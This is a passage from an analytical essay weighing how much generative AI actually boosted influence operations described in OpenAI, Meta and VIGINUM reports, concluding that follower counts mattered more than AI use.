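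In the Fish Food case, OpenAI concluded that the size of an account's following probably mattered more to a post's reach than the use of AI. It found six posts, all generated from a single prompt, on six X accounts. The post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The sample is small and the posts differed in wording, but the gap in views is too large for wording to be a likely explanation.

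Every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Meta's report used generative AI, yet their followings ranged from a few hundred to more than 280,000, so access to AI can't explain that difference either.

The invented people on Instagram are a stronger example of what AI can add. Before video generators, the operators would have needed actors to play analysts and former officials speaking to the camera. But the Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers between them. The network's videos may have done better on TikTok and YouTube, but Meta gave no figures for those platforms.

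To measure what AI added to the campaign, researchers would have to compare it with a similar one that didn't use AI. A rough comparison is Stop News, an operation whose use of AI-generated images fell drastically, according to VIGINUM, after Meta and OpenAI published their findings in 2024. The operation carried on, so the images can't have been essential.

Brandt's description of AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" influence operations therefore seems about right, though the acceleration was modest in the posts that OpenAI examined. Brandt also argued that AI makes it harder to find out who is behind a campaign, but this campaign's use of ChatGPT helped OpenAI find it.
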